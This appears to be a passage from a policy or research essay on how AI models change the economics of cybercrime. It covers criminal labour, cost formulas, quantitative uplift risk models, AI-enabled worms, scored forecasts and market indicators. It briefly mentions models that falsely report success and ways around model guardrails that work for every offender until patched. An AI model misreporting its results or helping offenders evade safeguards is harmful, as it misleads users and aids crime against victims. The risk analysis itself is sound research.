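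Suppose also that an attacker could get $10,000 from each of 1,000 larger companies and $1,000 from each of 100,000 small ones, and that every company blocks 80 percent of attacks. The cheaper attack raises the number of profitable targets from 1,000 to 101,000. But a group that can cash out only 15 times a month would still attack only the larger companies. Small victims are in most danger when collecting each payment takes little effort, for example when a program can collect ransoms in cryptocurrency without anyone negotiating.

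Defenders can use AI too. If it helped the small companies block 96 percent of attacks instead of 80, the average attempt would bring in $40, which is again less than it costs.

### A model compared with a hired specialist

A specialist whom a criminal group badly needs can demand a large share of the proceeds, as ransomware affiliates did. An AI model has a list price that does not depend on what the crime earns and includes no premium for the risk of arrest or of not being paid.

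Replacing a partner with a model also removes the risk that the partner will run off with the money. Suppose a crime needs five partners, each with an independent 90 percent chance of delivering. All five will deliver only 59 percent of the time. If a model that always delivers takes over the work of three, the figure rises to 81 percent. Garg and Dev (2024) argue similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* that when separate suppliers provide the phishing, malware and customer service for a ransomware scheme, the scheme is only as reliable as the weakest supplier. They expect groups to use AI to bring such work in-house.

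They also predict that a few large criminal organisations will sell AI-based tools to everyone else. There is little sign of this on open forums, where offenders mostly use mainstream products. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen more scams on the forums, generally by people pretending to resell access to Claude.

When criminals replace a specialist with an AI model, police lose the chance to turn that specialist into a witness, as the FBI did with El Chapo's phone engineer. But the company that runs the model can monitor what its customers ask for, and Hughes and colleagues point out that police could use chatbots to watch offenders. The company's records could expose thousands of offenders who have never met, much as one secure-phone company could expose all its customers, while a human informer usually exposes one group.

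Professional norms keep many skilled people out of crime, and guardrails serve a similar purpose in AI models. A group that needs a programmer can keep asking people until one agrees, and that person will probably stay willing. A way around a model's guardrails, by contrast, works for every offender who knows about it until the company fixes it.

A model's mistakes are a bigger problem when the user is a beginner. A good specialist usually notices and fixes errors, whereas a model may produce a false report of success. This matters little if the offender can easily try again, but a great deal if there is only one chance, such as a reply to a bank that is already suspicious.

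Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the provider can't monitor its use. Decision Marketing's *Alan Turing Institute calls for new AI Crime Taskforce* reports a warning by British researchers that criminals were using new Chinese open-weight systems, which had fewer guardrails, for more advanced tasks. Forecasters therefore need to estimate both the date when the best monitored model can do each step of a crime and the date when an open-weight model can. If the second date is a year after the first, monitoring has given defenders up to a year of extra time.

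### Programmers who lose their jobs

AI may also make more human specialists available to criminals. Hughes and colleagues suggest that mass layoffs and a weak job market could push skilled developers into fraud and cybercrime, and that this may be the most important way AI disrupts cybercrime. They write that in earlier years, a booming technology industry had often drawn skilled people away from crime.

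The hiring formula shows how large the effect could be. The well-paid programmer in the earlier example, with a legal wage of $40,000, would accept no criminal offer below $68,750. If a layoff leaves the same person expecting only $15,000 from legal work, the lowest acceptable offer becomes

($15,000 + $15,000) ÷ 0.8 = $37,500

which is 45 percent less. The second $15,000 is the expected yearly cost of arrest, which has not changed.

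AI that lowers programmers' legal wages also lowers what criminals will pay them. A group that gets most of its code from a model for a few hundred dollars has little reason to offer a programmer $37,500. Forum prices for software were already falling in 2026, and some members mentioned doing low-paid manual work alongside fraud. Displaced programmers are more likely to add to crime if they know something besides how to code, such as how a former employer approves payments.

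Hughes and colleagues suggest that unemployed programmers may turn to cybercrime, but they do not count any who have. The closest precedent is the collapse of technical jobs after the Soviet Union ended, which does not isolate the effect of unemployment. The possibility still complicates forecasting, because a wave of capable newcomers would look like proof that AI had taught beginners to hack, even if all of them had been professional programmers until recently.

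### Models that estimate uplift step by step

Since 2025, several groups have tried to quantify AI's contribution to crime by dividing a crime into steps and estimating each one. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) began with a single step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group uses targeted emails to get into a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group then installs malware, takes control of the network, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25 percent chance of success at the malware step without AI.

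The researchers then showed security experts five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest a model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. Their answers averaged 30 to 35 percent for the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else changed, a rise from 25 to 65 percent would mean 2.6 times as many successful attacks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what to estimate.

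In December 2025 the research group SaferAI extended the method to whole crimes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the procedure, which starts from an estimate of the crime without AI and then asks how each factor changes as models pass harder tests. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Each model has the form

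yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the expected harm grows about fivefold, to $253 million, because the factors multiply.

The model assumes that an attack fails if any step fails, so it multiplies the chances of success at each step to get the overall chance. Five steps with a 70 percent chance each give a 17 percent chance overall, and raising one of them to 95 percent brings it to 23 percent. Improving any step therefore makes an attack more likely to succeed, but under the smallest-capacity rule, a group can complete more attacks only if it improves the step with the least capacity.

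A forecast needs both, and the SaferAI models mostly provide the first. The steps in these models come from a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, none of which is money laundering. A shortage of launderers could affect the result only if the experts considered it when estimating the number of attackers or attempts.

The researchers approached 43 human experts, nine of whom made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm were much higher than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as high.

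According to the simulated experts, the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It reduced expected harm from elite espionage and from ransomware against large companies. In the espionage scenario, several factors each decreased slightly, and multiplying them together produced a large decrease in expected harm. Part of the reduction in both scenarios was an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the most damaging outcomes. AI added many attackers and successful attacks against small companies but few against large ones, as one would expect if it mainly made low-value victims profitable to attack.

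No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. If a lack of skill had been keeping large numbers of people out, the number of attackers should have explained most of it. This finding is weak evidence against the labour explanation, because it is based on what a language model guessed about criminals. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Yuan and Murphy, 2026) also models risk as a network of linked probabilities, with phishing as its case study.

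### One scarce skill: the case of worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study a crime in which one skill may be the binding constraint. A worm that destroys data across the world needs what they call an elite exploit, which works on widely used software, gives the attacker high-level control, and lets the worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. They judge such an exploit much harder to make than the rest of the worm.

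Halstead and Righetti's best evidence is a leak that suddenly made a scarce skill available to anyone. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months other attackers had used them in the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively.

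The same episode also suggests a limit. Anyone could download the exploits, yet states, not ordinary criminals, have carried out the major worm attacks of recent years. Most offenders may have seen no profit in releasing a worm. However, Halstead and Righetti note that individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, when doing so was easier and even less profitable.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, 17 to 21 security experts and forecasters with strong track records took part in each round of a survey. They imagined that a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could develop an elite exploit after three months of full-time work with an AI model. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

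These figures assume an open-weight model with no safeguards. The median respondent thought keeping the model proprietary and guarded would reduce the risk, as would giving defenders access four months early, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted four months would be enough. Respondents also expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled, who are the people the labour explanation is about.

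### When the number of offenders stops mattering

All these calculations start from a number of attackers and a number of attempts per attacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that this approach could become invalid if models can run whole attacks by themselves at machine speed, because the volume of attacks may then depend on what AI can do and no longer on how many people want to attack. One offender with enough computing power could then matter more than a thousand recruits. The remaining limits would be computing power, access to a model and, for theft, cash-out.

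Many of the paper's inputs have little evidence behind them. Its estimates are also upper bounds, because it leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders. This omission matters more for distant forecasts than for near ones. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* describes a consultation whose participants expect attackers to gain first, though the advantage may later shift to defenders if they invest and cooperate.

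### How dated forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI crime have a short and mixed record. In September 2023, Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked users of the forecasting site whether language models would play an important part in a major cyberattack before 2025. The 132 forecasters put the chance at 0.4 percent. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked on the same site about a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack, and forecasters put the chance at 0.5 percent. Neither event happened. The forecasters deserve only modest credit, since these appear to be the probabilities when the questions closed, with almost no time left for either event to happen.

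People who worked in security expected far more. Security Magazine's *93% of security leaders anticipate daily AI attacks by 2025* (2024) reports Netacea's survey of British and American security leaders, in which 65 percent also expected criminals to use AI in most cyberattacks. Nobody can properly score the forecast of daily attacks, because the result depends on what counts as an AI attack. If one AI-written phishing email is enough, daily attacks by 2025 were a near certainty, but if the AI has to do most of the hacking, the leaders were probably too early, because Anthropic's accounts of such campaigns date from the second half of 2025.

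The journalist Jamie Bartlett was more cautious. ITWeb's *AI cybercrime threat fails to materialise* (2025) quotes him as saying in early April 2025 that criminals saw AI's potential but, like most lawful businesses, were still struggling to work out how to use it. He expected very high-quality deepfake phishing attacks within 12 to 18 months, or by about October 2026 at the latest.

The evidence does not clearly confirm Bartlett's forecast. By July 2026, Hughes and colleagues had seen no real discussion on open forums of successful deepfake fraud against companies, but the groups most likely to commit it would not post there. Bartlett also didn't say how many attacks he expected or how good the fakes would have to be, so a few good ones would be enough to confirm his forecast, and their absence from forums can't refute it.

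*AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), a report for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, looked five years ahead. It found that criminal use of AI was at an early stage, but also found widespread evidence of a "substantial acceleration", especially in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. The researchers spent four months on interviews and consultation with government, industry and police, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. Burton warned that criminal use would expand rapidly unless police got better tools.

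The report seems to have been right about where AI would help. Forum members also found AI more useful for romance fraud and other deception than for hacking. It is much less clear how much crime AI has added. The National Crime Agency (2026) reports that British cases of fraud using stolen card details without the physical card rose 22 percent, from 1.36 million in the first half of 2024 to 1.66 million in the first half of 2025. But the agency links the rise to stolen data on sale in online markets, and the first period predates the report. The five years run until 2030, so it is too early to judge the larger warning.

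Forecasters have, by contrast, underestimated how soon models would gain new capabilities. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert expected a model to bring elite exploits within reach of moderately skilled hackers in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both answers came before Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now call them conservative. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought that models would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that models already matched such a team.

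Models have improved faster than forecasters expected, while the harm has been smaller than many security professionals expected. The smallest-capacity rule would produce this pattern, because a model can improve greatly at one step while another step still limits the total. A delay between a new ability and its use in crime would produce it too. Another year or two of data should help distinguish these explanations, since a delay ends by itself but a shortage of launderers may not.

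Later forecasts are somewhat easier to check. Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026) discusses an estimate that AI will add $100 billion a year to the world's cyber costs, an increase of 20 percent, which implies existing costs of about $500 billion. The post describes the figure as realistic but expresses uncertainty about how many incidents it assumes. If the costs include spending on defence, they could rise by 20 percent without any increase in crime.

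### Indicators to watch

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no widely accepted framework for evaluating what AI can do in cyberattacks or for tracking how it develops. Researchers can still look for signs of change in the criminal economy, and prices are among the easiest to collect. A fall in the price of malware is weak evidence by itself, because competition or falling demand could cause it. It is more informative when considered with launderers' fees and the number of crimes.

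| Malware prices | Cash-out fees | Completed crimes | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rise | Rise a little | Models have replaced specialists, and cash-out is now the limit |
| Fall | Steady or falling | Rise a lot | Both steps have become easier |
| Fall | Steady | Steady | Technical specialists were not the limit |
| Steady | Steady | Rise | More victims or weaker defences |

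Police action could disturb any of these readings. A wave of arrests among launderers would raise their fees even if models had changed nothing.

Offenders' prior skill is more direct evidence. Police and courts could record whether people charged with computer break-ins had ever programmed or worked in technology. AI would be replacing skill if more of them had no such background and had used a model for the technical work, whereas the job market would be the better explanation if more of them were recently laid-off developers. Arrests are a biased sample because beginners are easier to catch, so a change over time is more informative than the share in any one year.

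If small criminal groups begin to earn what only large ones used to, AI models are probably replacing colleagues. That would not mean beginners could do the same, because one expert with a model may be replacing five other experts. Groups also shrink when members stop trusting one another, as carders did after police infiltrated their forums, so researchers should compare income per member as well as headcount.

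Attackers already exploit software flaws much sooner after disclosure than they did five years ago. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, reports that the first confirmed attack used to come about 10 months after disclosure and now comes after 3 hours. Organisations take 243 days on average to install a fix. Healey also cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned known flaws into eight working exploits in hours, for well under $20,000.

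A first attack needs only one capable attacker, however, so the fall to 3 hours mainly shows that the fastest attackers have become faster. The time from the first attack to the thousandth, by many unconnected offenders, would better measure how quickly everyone else follows. If that time shrinks before anyone sells a ready-made tool for the flaw, ordinary offenders are probably getting the skill from a model. A drop only after such a tool goes on sale would mean that packaging the skill into a product still matters as much as it did for Zeus.

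The loss of a specialist is a similar test. After the arrest of Blackhole's author in 2013, no rival fully replaced his exploit kit for at least eight months. Bartlett estimated that a dark net market usually takes six to 12 months to rebuild after a police takedown. If criminals now replace a lost author's product within weeks, and the replacement comes from people who had never written one, a model is probably doing work that once depended on a single person. Markets may still take as long as before to recover, because customers who fear that the police are running the website will stay away even though a model can rebuild it in a day.
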